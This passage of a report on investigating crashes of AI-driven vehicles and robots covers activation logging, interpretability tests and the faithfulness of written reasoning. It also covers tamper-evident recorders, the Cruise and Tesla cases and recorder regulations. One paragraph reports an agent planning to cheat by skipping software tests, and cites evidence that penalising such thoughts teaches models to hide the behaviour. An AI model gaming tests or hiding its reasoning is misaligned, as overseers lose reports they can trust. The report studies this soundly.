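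The essay also suggests keeping summaries such as averages during routine operation and full activations only at flagged moments, but averages can lose information that investigators need. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. One of them, π0.5, computes 50 future actions at a time, with separate activations for each. Replacing these activations with a version rebuilt from their average reduced the robot's success rate from 89.9 to 3.3 percent, because the average no longer distinguished approaching an object from gripping it. Investigators who had only the averages would lack that distinction too.

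Recomputed activations explain an accident only if they come from the network that was controlling the machine. Gagvani and colleagues ran their network on drives that Waymo had recorded, so its activations relate to the path it would have chosen, not to what the Waymo car did.

### What maps and probes can show

An attribution map colours the parts of an image that contributed most to a network's output. The software divides the output score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. If one unit added 3 and another added 1 to a score of 4, they receive three quarters and one quarter of it. The software then repeats the division layer by layer back to the pixels.

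A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers may first translate the activations into features that are easier to interpret. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each set of activations from a few features in a long list. They then label each feature by looking at the images in which it is strongest. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) applied this method to two driving networks that score possible paths and pick the best. In one scene, a feature for the yellow markings at left turns was strongly active, but it lowered the score of the path the network chose, which went straight on. An investigator who only listed the active features could have mistaken it for a reason for that choice.

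Motzkus and Bernhard warn that the maps can also mislead. A feature may represent the lighting or layout of the whole scene, which no single patch of the image shows, or it may depend on the car's speed rather than the camera. In one of the networks, the design of the image-processing layers could make the centre of the picture look important and hide the real signal.

A network's failure to detect an object is even harder to explain. One of the networks gives its highest traffic-light score when the scene contains no traffic light, because the score reflects a lack of evidence for a violation. If that network drove through a red light it had failed to detect, a map of the score would not highlight any particular part of the scene. The same problem probably arises with missed pedestrians, which investigators most need to explain.

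A probe is a small classifier trained to read one fact from a network's activations. It can show that the network held the information, but not that the network used it. Grant and colleagues trained probes that identified the type of instruction a robot had received with over 99 percent accuracy, although the instruction often made little difference to the robot's behaviour. When told not to do a task, the model π0.5 did it anyway in 96.7 percent of 30 trials, compared with 86.7 percent when told to do it. The instruction mattered much more when the scene did not make the task obvious. On one set of such tasks, π0.5 succeeded 92.6 percent of the time with the correct instruction and 5.8 percent with none.

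Gagvani and colleagues found that groups of features in their network matched the planned route (left, right or straight on) in 98.3 percent of scenes. They did not give the grouping method any route information, but the network receives the route as an input, so finding it in the activations is unsurprising.

### Changing an activation and running the network again

To find out whether a decision depended on an activation, engineers have to change the activation. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the value saved from another and measures how the output changes. This applies the but-for test inside the network. Replay lets engineers patch activations in the decision that led to the accident, using the recorded images.

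Patching every activation separately takes too long, so engineers often estimate the effects first. In attribution patching, they calculate

estimated effect = slope × (activation − average activation)

where the slope is how fast the output changes as the activation changes. A feature with an activation of 5, an average of 2 and a slope of 0.1 has an estimated effect of 0.3. Motzkus and Bernhard used such estimates to draw up a shortlist, then patched each feature on it to its average to measure the exact effect.

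In one experiment, features for a car ahead influenced a driving network's traffic-light score. Cars queue at red lights, so the network had probably learned to treat a nearby car as a sign of one. Setting to zero three features that seemed to have a bad influence on several scores raised the network's overall driving score from 0.496 to 0.593. Part of that gain only made up for the drop caused by adding the autoencoder, because the original network had scored 0.524 without it. The car also became more cautious, and its score for making progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538. The experiment shows that the three features affected the network's driving overall, but it does not explain any single decision.

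Gagvani and colleagues tested whether the features that respond to a hazard also make the car brake. They edited photographs to turn a green light red or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, noted which features responded, and then increased each of those features directly. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in the other. An investigator who finds that a "pedestrian" feature was active would still need to test whether it affected what the car did.

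Replacing many activations at once has the clearest effects. Grant and colleagues recorded the activations in a robot's neural network during one task and inserted them while the robot faced a different scene with a different instruction. The model π0.5 followed the movements of the recorded task in 99.6 percent of 1,968 simulated episodes. The figures for two other models, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, were only 52.1 and 57.0 percent, so a finding about one design may not hold for another.

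They repeated the test with π0.5 on a real robot arm. The arm switched to the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It never switched without the inserted activations, and it switched once in 48 trials with random ones. When they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm with inserted activations still reached for the old position in all 50 trials. The activations therefore carried a position to reach for, not just a goal such as "pick up the block". Without them the arm went to the object's new position, so the test does not show that the robot normally ignores where things are.

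Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92 percent of the feature and task combinations they tried, probably because several features carry the same information. An investigator who removes features one at a time could wrongly rule out all the features that share it, just as the but-for test clears two faults when either alone would have caused the crash. Removing related features together avoids this.

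### Reasons that a controller writes down

Some controllers write a sentence such as "Slow down for the pedestrian" before producing a path, and storing this text takes up almost no space on a recorder. *Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving* (2021) proposed recording a car's explanations alongside its actions, so that if two cars crashed without witnesses, investigators could tell which one made the wrong decision. This would work only if the explanations were faithful, meaning that they reflected how the car made its decision.

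Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) suggested in *More Than Meets the Eye?* that the reasoning a driving model writes is a by-product of training and does not cause its plan. Their evidence was a comparison of models trained with and without particular kinds of information. This shows whether learning to write reasons improves driving, but not whether a trained model's path depends on the reasons it has just written.

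Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasoning text of trained models and had each model produce a driving path from the edited text. They subtracted the change in path caused by a harmless rewording from the change caused by the edit, then compared the difference with the change caused by blanking the cameras. The table gives results for three of their four models on the same set of real drives.

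| Model | Path ended on the side given in the text | Effect of replacing the decision in the text | Effect of deleting the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 scenes | 10% of the effect of blanking the cameras | 26% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 15% | 7% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | 19% | 0.2% |

AutoVLA's text was a good guide to its path, and the two agreed in 187 of 202 scenes on a second set of drives. But on both sets, deleting the text moved the path more than reversing its meaning did. The text and the path probably agreed mostly because both came from the same images. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, notes that some models are built this way, with a path that does not explicitly depend on the text.

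In Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, changing the meaning of the text affected the path more than in the other models, but the left or right in the model's own text predicted where the path ended no better than chance. That comparison may be somewhat unfair, because many of the sentences describe a small nudge round an obstacle, and a car that nudges left and then returns to its lane ends up no further left than it started. Even so, an investigator could not use the text to establish which way the car had planned to go.

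*CausalDriveBench* (2026) found even less influence. It gave two models contradictory reasons for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration in the same scene, and the paths were nearly identical whenever the model had either camera images or the car's recent motion. It measured no influence in Alpamayo-1.5, which does not quite fit the 19 percent above. The two studies used different edits and measures, but both found that visual input affects the car's driving far more than its written reasons do.

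A driving model can predict better paths without reasoning better. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compared Alpamayo models before and after further training on 200 samples. After the training, the models often predicted better paths even when their reasoning had stayed the same or worsened.

Foutter and colleagues also propose consistency checks that an investigator could apply to a log. The description should match the images, the justification should follow from the description, the manoeuvre should follow from the justification, and the path should fit both the manoeuvre and the justification. They show that a fully faithful model would pass every check, so a failure is evidence that the text does not reflect the decision. Passing proves much less, because a model can write a consistent explanation and compute its path in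 some other way.

Logged reasoning still has uses. When Manalu and colleagues erased an object from the images, the model's new text no longer mentioned it in any of the cases they examined. A mention of a pedestrian is therefore reasonable evidence that the model detected her, although the lack of a mention is weak evidence that it missed her. Engineers can also test a stated reason by erasing the pedestrian from the recorded images and running the model again. The recorder should keep the text in any case, because a model that reads its own text before choosing a path needs the same text for an exact replay.

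Designers could make the text more reliable by forcing the controller to use it. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) turns a language model's factual statements into explicit constraints on the planner. A logged statement that limits the choice of path helps cause the decision, as an object list does in modular software, though the statement may be wrong.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a test in which an OpenAI agent wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat by skipping software tests. The paper also cites evidence that penalising a model for writing such thoughts can teach it to hide the behaviour. A manufacturer that trains its robots to write reassuring reasons could therefore make the record misleading, even if nobody edits the logs.

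### Causes that someone can act on

An investigator may not need to know exactly why a network decided as it did. According to the 2020 framework by Winfield and colleagues, the aim of an investigation is to produce practical, achievable and targeted recommendations. The framework draws on the "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when holes in several layers of defence line up. Closing a hole in any one layer could therefore prevent the next accident. The fail-safe that investigators recommended for the exoskeleton would protect its wearer whatever had cut the power. Similarly, an independent emergency brake could stop a delivery robot even if nobody learned why its network had missed a pedestrian.

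This reply also covers causes that the network's activations could never reveal. In Tempe, the recorded data did not contain Uber's poor oversight of its operators. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that offers generic advice because a request limit has blocked its access to the customer's order history. Its activations would show a network working normally on incomplete information. They recommend classifying each cause in whichever way best helps people find a remedy.

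Full access to a network does not guarantee an explanation of its behaviour. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company could examine every weight, but it could say only that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem.

*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) considers a car that hits a pedestrian when there are no eyewitnesses. It argues that a proper inspection needs intelligible reasons why the car kept going. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) argues that investigators need more technical detail than ordinary users, but finds it unclear how regulators would set minimum requirements for a system that explains itself.

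Their case is strongest when investigators need to know how far a fault extends. Suppose a network drives through a red light on an empty road because it has learned to rely on the car ahead. Retraining it on images of that junction may fix the fault there but leave it everywhere else. If engineers know that the network relies on other cars, a better remedy is to train it on red lights with no traffic. But they can confirm that reliance without interpreting the network's activations, by adding a car to the recorded images and checking whether the network now stops. Studying the network's internals is most useful for suggesting which of the many possible changes to the images to try.

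Switching off an input is sometimes enough to explain a network's decision. Motzkus and Bernhard removed one network's rear-camera images and found that none of its features changed. If a car with that network reversed into someone, investigators might see the person clearly in the recorded images and spend weeks asking why the network had misread them. Running the network once without the rear camera would show that it had never used those images, which is what the manufacturer would need to fix.

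## Protecting the record and deciding who can read it

An engineer can rerun a network without the rear camera's input only if the crash images still exist, nobody has changed them, and the manufacturer hands over all of them in a format that others can open. A log that fails any of these four conditions can mislead an investigator or be useless.

| Property | How a delivery robot's log could lack it | Main protection |
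|---|---|---|
| Survival | A lorry crushes the memory unit | Strong casing, copies elsewhere |
| Integrity | Someone changes a logged speed after the collision | Hash chain, signatures |
| Completeness | The maker hands over 20 seconds and leaves out the next ten | Numbered entries, an outside record of the log's length |
| Readability | Only the maker's software can decode the memory | Published format, rules on access |

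*In-vehicle data recording, storage and access management in autonomous vehicles* requires a recorder to provide confidentiality, integrity and availability, the usual three aims of computer security. It does not include completeness, which is the hardest of the four to check from outside.

### Surviving the crash

An airliner's flight recorder keeps its data in an armoured memory unit that must withstand a shock of 3,400 times gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C and the water pressure at a depth of 6,000 metres. Few robots could carry such a casing, and a burning car battery can stay hot for longer than an hour.

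A connected machine can send a copy away before a fire reaches its memory, but the connection limits how much it can send. Over a mobile link of 50 megabits a second, the 45 gigabytes that eight cameras produce in 30 seconds would take two hours to send. The object list for the same 30 seconds is about 2 megabytes and would take a third of a second. It therefore makes sense to send the object list first, then a few compressed images, then the rest if the machine still works.

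### Hash chains

A hash chain links the entries of a log by including each entry's hash, or fingerprint, in the calculation of the next:

fingerprint(i) = H(fingerprint(i − 1), entry(i))

As a toy example, suppose each new fingerprint is calculated by multiplying the previous one by 17, adding the new entry, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 997. The chain starts from 1, and each entry is a robot's speed in centimetres per second.

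| Entry | Speed | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 17 × 1 + 140 = 157 | 157 |
| 2 | 140 | 17 × 157 + 140 = 2,809 | 815 |
| 3 | 60 | 17 × 815 + 60 = 13,915 | 954 |

Suppose somebody changes the second speed to 100 after a collision, to make it look as if the robot braked earlier. The second fingerprint should now be 775, but the log still holds 815. If the forger corrects that number too, the third fingerprint no longer matches, because it should now be 274. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate every fingerprint from the altered entry onward.

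The forger can do that because the rule is public, and the altered log will then be consistent from start to end. The only sign of tampering is that the chain ends in 274 instead of 954. Someone beyond the forger's reach must therefore keep the original last fingerprint, called an anchor.

Real recorders would use a function such as SHA-256, which produces a 32-byte fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry with the same fingerprint, whereas a forger can defeat the toy rule by adding 997 to a speed.

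Without an anchor, checking the chain does not reveal that entries are missing from the end. If the forger deletes the third and last entry, the first two still pass the check, and the log appears to stop before the robot slowed down. If the robot sends its latest fingerprint to an outside server every second, which uses about 115 kilobytes an hour, nobody can remove more than the last second or so unnoticed. If the connection drops, the forger can remove everything recorded since the last fingerprint reached the server. A ring buffer causes a similar problem at the start of the chain because it overwrites the oldest entries, so the recorder must keep the fingerprint of the last entry it overwrote.

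A chain also doesn't detect data that were false when the recorder stored them. If a detector mistook a pedestrian for a litter bin, the chain preserves "litter bin", and it would preserve an invented speed too. The best check on false data is a second source built by a different company, as the Volvo's own modules were in Tempe.

### Signatures and secure hardware

A digital signature is a number that the recorder computes from an entry and a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key. A forger without the secret key can recalculate the fingerprints but cannot sign them. Signatures give little protection against a forger who works for the manufacturer if the manufacturer has a copy of the key.

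The usual way to protect the signing key is a tamper-resistant chip that creates the key internally, signs the data it receives and never releases the key. The chip can also number its signatures with a counter that only goes up, so if the counter stands at 3 and the log holds two entries, one is missing. But the chip signs whatever data the driving software sends it, whether or not the data is true.

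A signature also shows only that a record has not changed since it was signed. The published copy of a court order in the Tesla case below ends with a statement by the US Government Publishing Office that nobody has altered the document since its release. The office signed it in December 2025, eight months after the judge signed the order, so its signature does not rule out changes made in between. A recorder should therefore sign data within a fraction of a second of the measurement, rather than when an engineer downloads it.

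### Cruise: a complete log and an incomplete account

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise (2024) commissioned and published two outside reviews. The engineering firm Exponent examined the technical cause, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators. Exponent's timeline counts from the moment the Cruise car hit the woman:

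- 2.9 seconds before: the Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph. The Cruise car had correctly classified both, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision, but its planner did not consider that one might throw her into its lane.
- 0.78 seconds before: she landed in the car's lane.
- 0.25 seconds before: the car began to brake and steer. It hit her at 18.6 mph.
- 1.8 seconds after: the car stopped for less than a tenth of a second and moved off again, reaching 7.7 mph.
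- 8.8 seconds after: it stopped for good.

The car moved off because its software had misjudged where it hit her. Just before impact the lidars could detect only her raised leg, and the collision software placed her at the car's side instead of in front. The car was meant to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision and to pull over into the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but an error in its map kept the software from recognising this. It finally stopped because of a mismatch between the rotation of its wheels, not because it had detected the woman, although her feet and lower legs were visible to one of its cameras throughout.

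Exponent calculated that the car would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid her, so the first collision was probably unavoidable. But an alert human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have dragged her by driving on without checking.

The data explained the accident very well, but the people who needed the explanation did not get it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel worked out why from 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 people.

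| Time, 2–3 October | What happened at Cruise |
|---|---|
| 9:29 p.m. | The accident; within minutes, staff have a 14-second video that ends before the dragging |
| 10:04 p.m. | Staff make a slowed version for journalists |
| 2:14 a.m. | A 45-second video from nine cameras, which shows the dragging, is ready; the system notifies nobody |
| 2:23 a.m. | Photographs from the scene, some showing a trail of blood, are in a company database |
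| 3:45 a.m. | An engineering director tells colleagues that the car moved on after the impact |
| 6:28 a.m. | Staff receive a link to the full video |
| During the day | Cruise briefs NHTSA, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and city officials |

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials. Early news stories had blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident, and the company's leaders focused on showing that the Nissan had struck first. They decided to play the full video to officials and let it "speak for itself", without mentioning the dragging. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the full video clearly. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency.

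Cruise could time its car's movements to a hundredth of a second, but a forensic review of its computers could not establish which video its staff had played for the DMV in a meeting.

The written report is clearer evidence. NHTSA's first-day report form asks for details from before, during and after a crash. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise left the dragging out of that report and out of the next one, ten days after the accident. Cruise did give NHTSA the full video on the first day.

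Tamper protection would have made no difference here, because every frame of the 14-second video was genuine and a hash chain would have confirmed it. If the car had anchored the whole recording that night by sending its length and last fingerprint to the regulator, officials could have seen that any shorter clip was partial.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024) reports that NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million in September 2024. That November, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if the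 company breaks its terms.

The reviews and the prosecutors differ on intent. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found that the evidence did not establish a deliberate attempt to mislead. Ten months later, Cruise admitted providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and had not interviewed the regulators, but a company may also accept a charge partly to avoid a trial. The admission should probably count for more, though neither document shows what particular employees intended.

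### Benavides v. Tesla: data that the maker could not find

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S home through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but leaves the driver responsible. He dropped his phone and reached for it, and the car ran through a T-junction at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

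After a crash, a Tesla packs the Autopilot data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla can turn a snapshot into an "augmented" video of what the system detected and commanded. *Paint It Black* (Kushner, 2026) describes how a police investigator took the Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre, where a technician with no training in data recovery connected it and said the file was corrupted. The investigator closed the case without the snapshot.

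Benavides's family sued in 2021 and began asking for the crash data in May 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes their efforts to get it. Tesla produced a forward-facing video and diagnostic logs, but said that a search of its servers by two identifiers had found no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one.

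In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* reports that Tesla suggested switching them on to see what data remained. That is risky because a running computer writes to its own memory. Deleting a file usually only marks its space as free, so the contents remain until something overwrites them. An engineer who testified in forensic cases told Kushner that the 2019 visit to the service centre had damaged the data in this way.

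The plaintiffs' team copied the memory first, at a joint inspection on 30 October 2024. A hacker known as greentheonly read the chips directly, without Tesla's software, while a former Secret Service computer expert checked each step and made four identical copies for the parties. According to the Washington Post, quoted in FlowingData (2025), the hacker found the key data, which had been marked for deletion, within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash.

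Judge Beth Bloom ruled in April 2025 that Tesla had possessed the snapshot all along. The plaintiffs wanted the court to enter judgment against Tesla, or at least treat the car as defective. Bloom refused because she found negligence but not enough evidence of bad faith, and she noted that the plaintiffs had the data three months before the trial. Tesla had to pay their costs of obtaining, evaluating and testing the data. In a deposition that Kushner describes, the company's Autopilot manager gave a somewhat different explanation, saying that somebody at Tesla had probably deleted the snapshot as part of a large batch. The only copy that outsiders could examine was in the wrecked car's computer, which the police happened to have kept for five years.

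The recovered data helped both sides. The augmented video showed that the system had identified the end of the road, the stop sign and the parked SUV, but had not issued a forward collision warning. The plaintiffs said the radar had detected the SUV from more than 350 feet, a distance the car would cover in nearly four seconds at 62 mph. But McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the speed control, and Tesla argued that no car available in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

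On 1 August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. It is unclear how much the missing snapshot influenced the jury. Two experts interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) instead emphasised that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and monitored them inadequately. The plaintiffs could argue both points from the car's design, but they needed the recovered data to show that the system had detected the SUV.

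Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the trial evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) makes the strongest case for the company. It argues that Florida law judges a car by the standards of its year, that the features the plaintiffs wanted were not customary in 2019, and that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane could make cars brake unnecessarily. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The plaintiffs reply that the jury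 heard enough to find that Autopilot's defects contributed and that McGee had been misled about its safety, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026). Tesla again asked the court to vacate the verdict in November, according to *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026), and the court had apparently not ruled by early December.

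### Who should be able to read the log

Manufacturers have a legitimate interest in keeping logs private because intermediate results reveal what their software can detect, how far ahead it plans and what thresholds it uses. Competitors would like this information, and attackers could exploit it. Cruise blacked out parts of Exponent's report on these grounds. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) criticised the heavy redaction of the technical analysis. The published text still gives the root cause but omits the passages that explain how the collision software sets its thresholds, so an outside engineer can't check whether a different setting would have stopped the car.

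Drivers, passengers and passers-by object for a different reason, privacy. A recorder with eight cameras films everybody on the street, and almost none of them will ever be in an accident. The owner loses privacy too. The Florida investigator sought McGee's usual routes and connected devices, and the car's records showed a 13-minute call to an airline that ended two seconds after the crash. Alhabib and Yadav (2024), in *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles*, warn that automated vehicles may track their owners and passengers, but they also want data protected from tampering because investigators need them after an accident. Companies can use the privacy argument to their own advantage. Cruise's chief executive wanted to show journalists only four seconds of video, reportedly to spare viewers the woman's injuries, and those four seconds also showed the Nissan at fault.

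Investigators and victims answer that a record only the maker controls is poor evidence. In 2018 the NTSB depended on Tesla and Uber for data about fatal crashes. Fortune (2018) reported that the NTSB had asked for a standard that would make such data "readily available", and that NHTSA replied that it was working on one with industry groups. Sole control can also hurt an honest manufacturer. According to a correction to Kushner's article, lawyers in a Texas crash case alleged that Tesla had probably deleted Autopilot data, then found during the case that it had not.

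These interests conflict less than they seem to, because each side needs different data at different times. A small standard extract in a published format would be enough to answer most questions about speed, control and detected objects without exposing the software. To find out why a detector failed, investigators or the parties' experts could examine the full log under a confidentiality order. The four copies made in Miami are a good model for disputes, since every side got the same data from one supervised extraction.

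A company can blur faces in the public version of a record, but blurring an image changes its fingerprint, or hash. If the recorder hashes each image separately and chains the hashes, the company can blur or withhold some images and still prove that the others are unaltered. Investigators would get the originals.

A neutral custodian could hold a copy of the log, as the Chinese expert proposed after the Xiaomi crash. Encrypting the copy and splitting the key between the custodian and a court can keep the custodian from reading it. For example, if the key is 7,305, the custodian could hold 2,918 and the court 4,387. Adding the two numbers restores the key, and neither reveals it alone if the addition wraps round at 10,000. However, a single store of street video from every car would tempt thieves and governments. A custodian who held only fingerprints of the logs would avoid that risk and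 could prove that a company had altered its log, but could not replace a lost one.

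## What the rules require machines to record

A custodian can preserve only what the recorder stored. For most machines the maker decides what to record, but lawmakers have begun to set minimum requirements, mainly for road vehicles. These range from a few lines of event flags to 14 seconds of camera images, and several are not yet binding.

| Rule | Machines covered | What the recorder must store | Position in December 2026 |
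|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Driverless vehicles in set areas or on set routes, and automated valet parking | 17 kinds of event flag, each with time, place and software version | In force since 2022 |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Cars, vans, lorries, buses and light four-wheelers with an ADS | Event flags, plus time-series data and images around a trigger | Voted in June 2026, not yet in force |
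| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Passenger and goods vehicles with an ADS | The same, with the same rule on images | Voted in June 2026; each country must write it into its own law |
| UN Regulation No. 160 | Cars and vans | EDR data around a crash | Binding in the EU |
| US EDR rule | Light vehicles whose makers fit an EDR | EDR data around a crash | In force; 20 seconds before a crash from September 2028 |
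| China's GB 44497 | Vehicles with automated driving functions | DSSAD data on single events and on stretches of time | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Events relevant to risk, with no fixed list for machines | Passed in 2024; start dates below |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines whose safety software has "self-evolving behaviour" | Data on safety decisions, kept for a year | Applies from 20 January 2027 |

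### The EU's 17 occurrences

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. Its second annex lists the event flags that a vehicle must store while its automated system is active, and calls them occurrences:

- Control: the system is switched on or restarted; it is switched off; it sends a request to a remote operator; the operator sends a request or an input.
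- Emergencies: an emergency operation starts; it ends; the system detects a collision; the EDR triggers.
- Safe stops: the vehicle begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is meant to bring it to a safe stop; it reaches that stopped state.
- Faults: the automated system fails, with a description; another part of the vehicle fails.
- Lanes: a lane change starts, ends or is abandoned; an intentional crossing of a lane line starts or ends.

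Each entry contains the flag, the reason for it "as appropriate", the date, the GPS position and the time. Times are in whole seconds and may be wrong by up to one second either way. If several entries share a timestamp, the record must still show their order. Readers must also be able to identify the software version installed at the time of each entry.

The reason may be the most useful of these fields, but the regulation does not define it. "Pedestrian in path, 12 metres" and "obstacle" could both count as the reason for an emergency operation, but an investigator could learn what the software had detected only from the longer entry.

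A driverless bus changes lanes many times a day, so the regulation requires the vehicle to store routine lane entries only if they fall within the 30 seconds before an emergency operation, a collision, an abandoned lane change or an EDR trigger. In practice, the recorder needs a small ring buffer for the lane-entry flags.

When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest entries first. A footnote recommends room for 2,500 timestamps to cover six months of use, or just under 14 a day. A driverless taxi that made 20 trips a day and switched its system on and off for each one would write 40 entries a day and fill that memory in about two months. The European Commission leaves how long data must remain available to other EU or national law, but the manufacturer has to document the storage capacity.

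A larger memory would cost almost nothing. At 64 bytes each, 2,500 entries take up 160 kilobytes, about a fortieth of an uncompressed image from a 1920 × 1080 camera.

For cars and vans, the data must survive impacts as severe as those in the UN's frontal and side crash tests. Makers of buses and lorries can instead pass a shock test on the storage device and mount it in the cab or another well-protected place. Investigators must be able to read the data through the standard diagnostic socket without the vehicle's main power supply, and the manufacturer must explain how. This part of the regulation has no fire test. The UN group on recorders discussed fire-resistant storage in February 2026 without reaching agreement, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026).

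Protection against tampering must be "adequate", for example through an anti-tampering design. A maker could meet this requirement with a sealed chip and no hash chain, signature or outside anchor, so an investigator might still have to trust the maker's assurance that no entry is missing.

If the vehicle also has an EDR, anyone who reads the crash data through the socket must also be able to get the flags from the 30 seconds before the trigger. For privacy, this extract contains no dates or clock times, only the number of seconds between each flag and the trigger. Investigators can use these intervals to put the flags and the crash data in order, but they need the full entries to match them with traffic camera footage or phone records.

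Under the EU rule, Cruise's car in the San Francisco dragging accident would probably have logged a detected collision, the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre and the final stop eight or nine seconds later, with GPS positions about six metres apart. An official who read those entries would have known that the car kept moving after the collision, which Cruise left out of its first reports. But the entries would not have shown that a woman was underneath, and the distance would have been uncertain because GPS can be wrong by several metres.

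In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation, adding tests and a 30 km/h speed limit for automated valet parking as a step towards approving such cars in unlimited numbers. Other driverless types remain under a scheme that allows at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year. The amendment does not change the 17 occurrences.

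### The UN rules and their 14 seconds of images

UN Regulation No. 185 goes much further on recorders, but it is not yet law. It belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's approvals of vehicles and parts. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes vehicle rules, voted for it in June 2026, and the United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. It becomes binding six months after that notice, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. A country that does not object can still give notice that it will not apply the regulation from that date.

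Global Technical Regulation No. 26 covers the same subject under a second agreement, from 1998, which includes the United States. A vote under that agreement does not by itself require any carmaker to fit a recorder. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to begin writing all or part of the text into its own law, and a country that finds it cannot do so gives written notice of the reason. In January 2026, NHTSA asked the American public whether the draft was feasible and whether it conflicted with existing US standards.

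The recorder provisions are in Annex 8 of Regulation No. 185 and Annex 6 of the global regulation. They grew out of a guidance text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, that combines two kinds of record:

- Event flags, such as switching the system on or off, its fallback responses, and exits from its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions for which the maker designed it.
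- Time-series data around a triggering event such as a collision, including the vehicle's motion and information from its sensors.

The EU list has no flag for leaving the design domain, but a vehicle that leaves it must start a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is flagged. The time-series data is a larger difference. Chen and Hynd point out that it lets regulators compare what the system did with what it should have done in that situation.

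In the draft that went to the forum in March 2026, the cell stating whether images were compulsory was blank. The following month, the group on recorders entered "Mandatory" and set a recording interval from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). At the four images a second that J3197 specifies, each camera would record 56 images.

Recording for seven seconds after the trigger is a great improvement on J3197, which stops at 250 milliseconds. In San Francisco, a 14-second record would have included the Nissan's collision with the woman and about three quarters of the dragging, but not the final stop. Recording until the vehicle comes to rest would therefore be better still.

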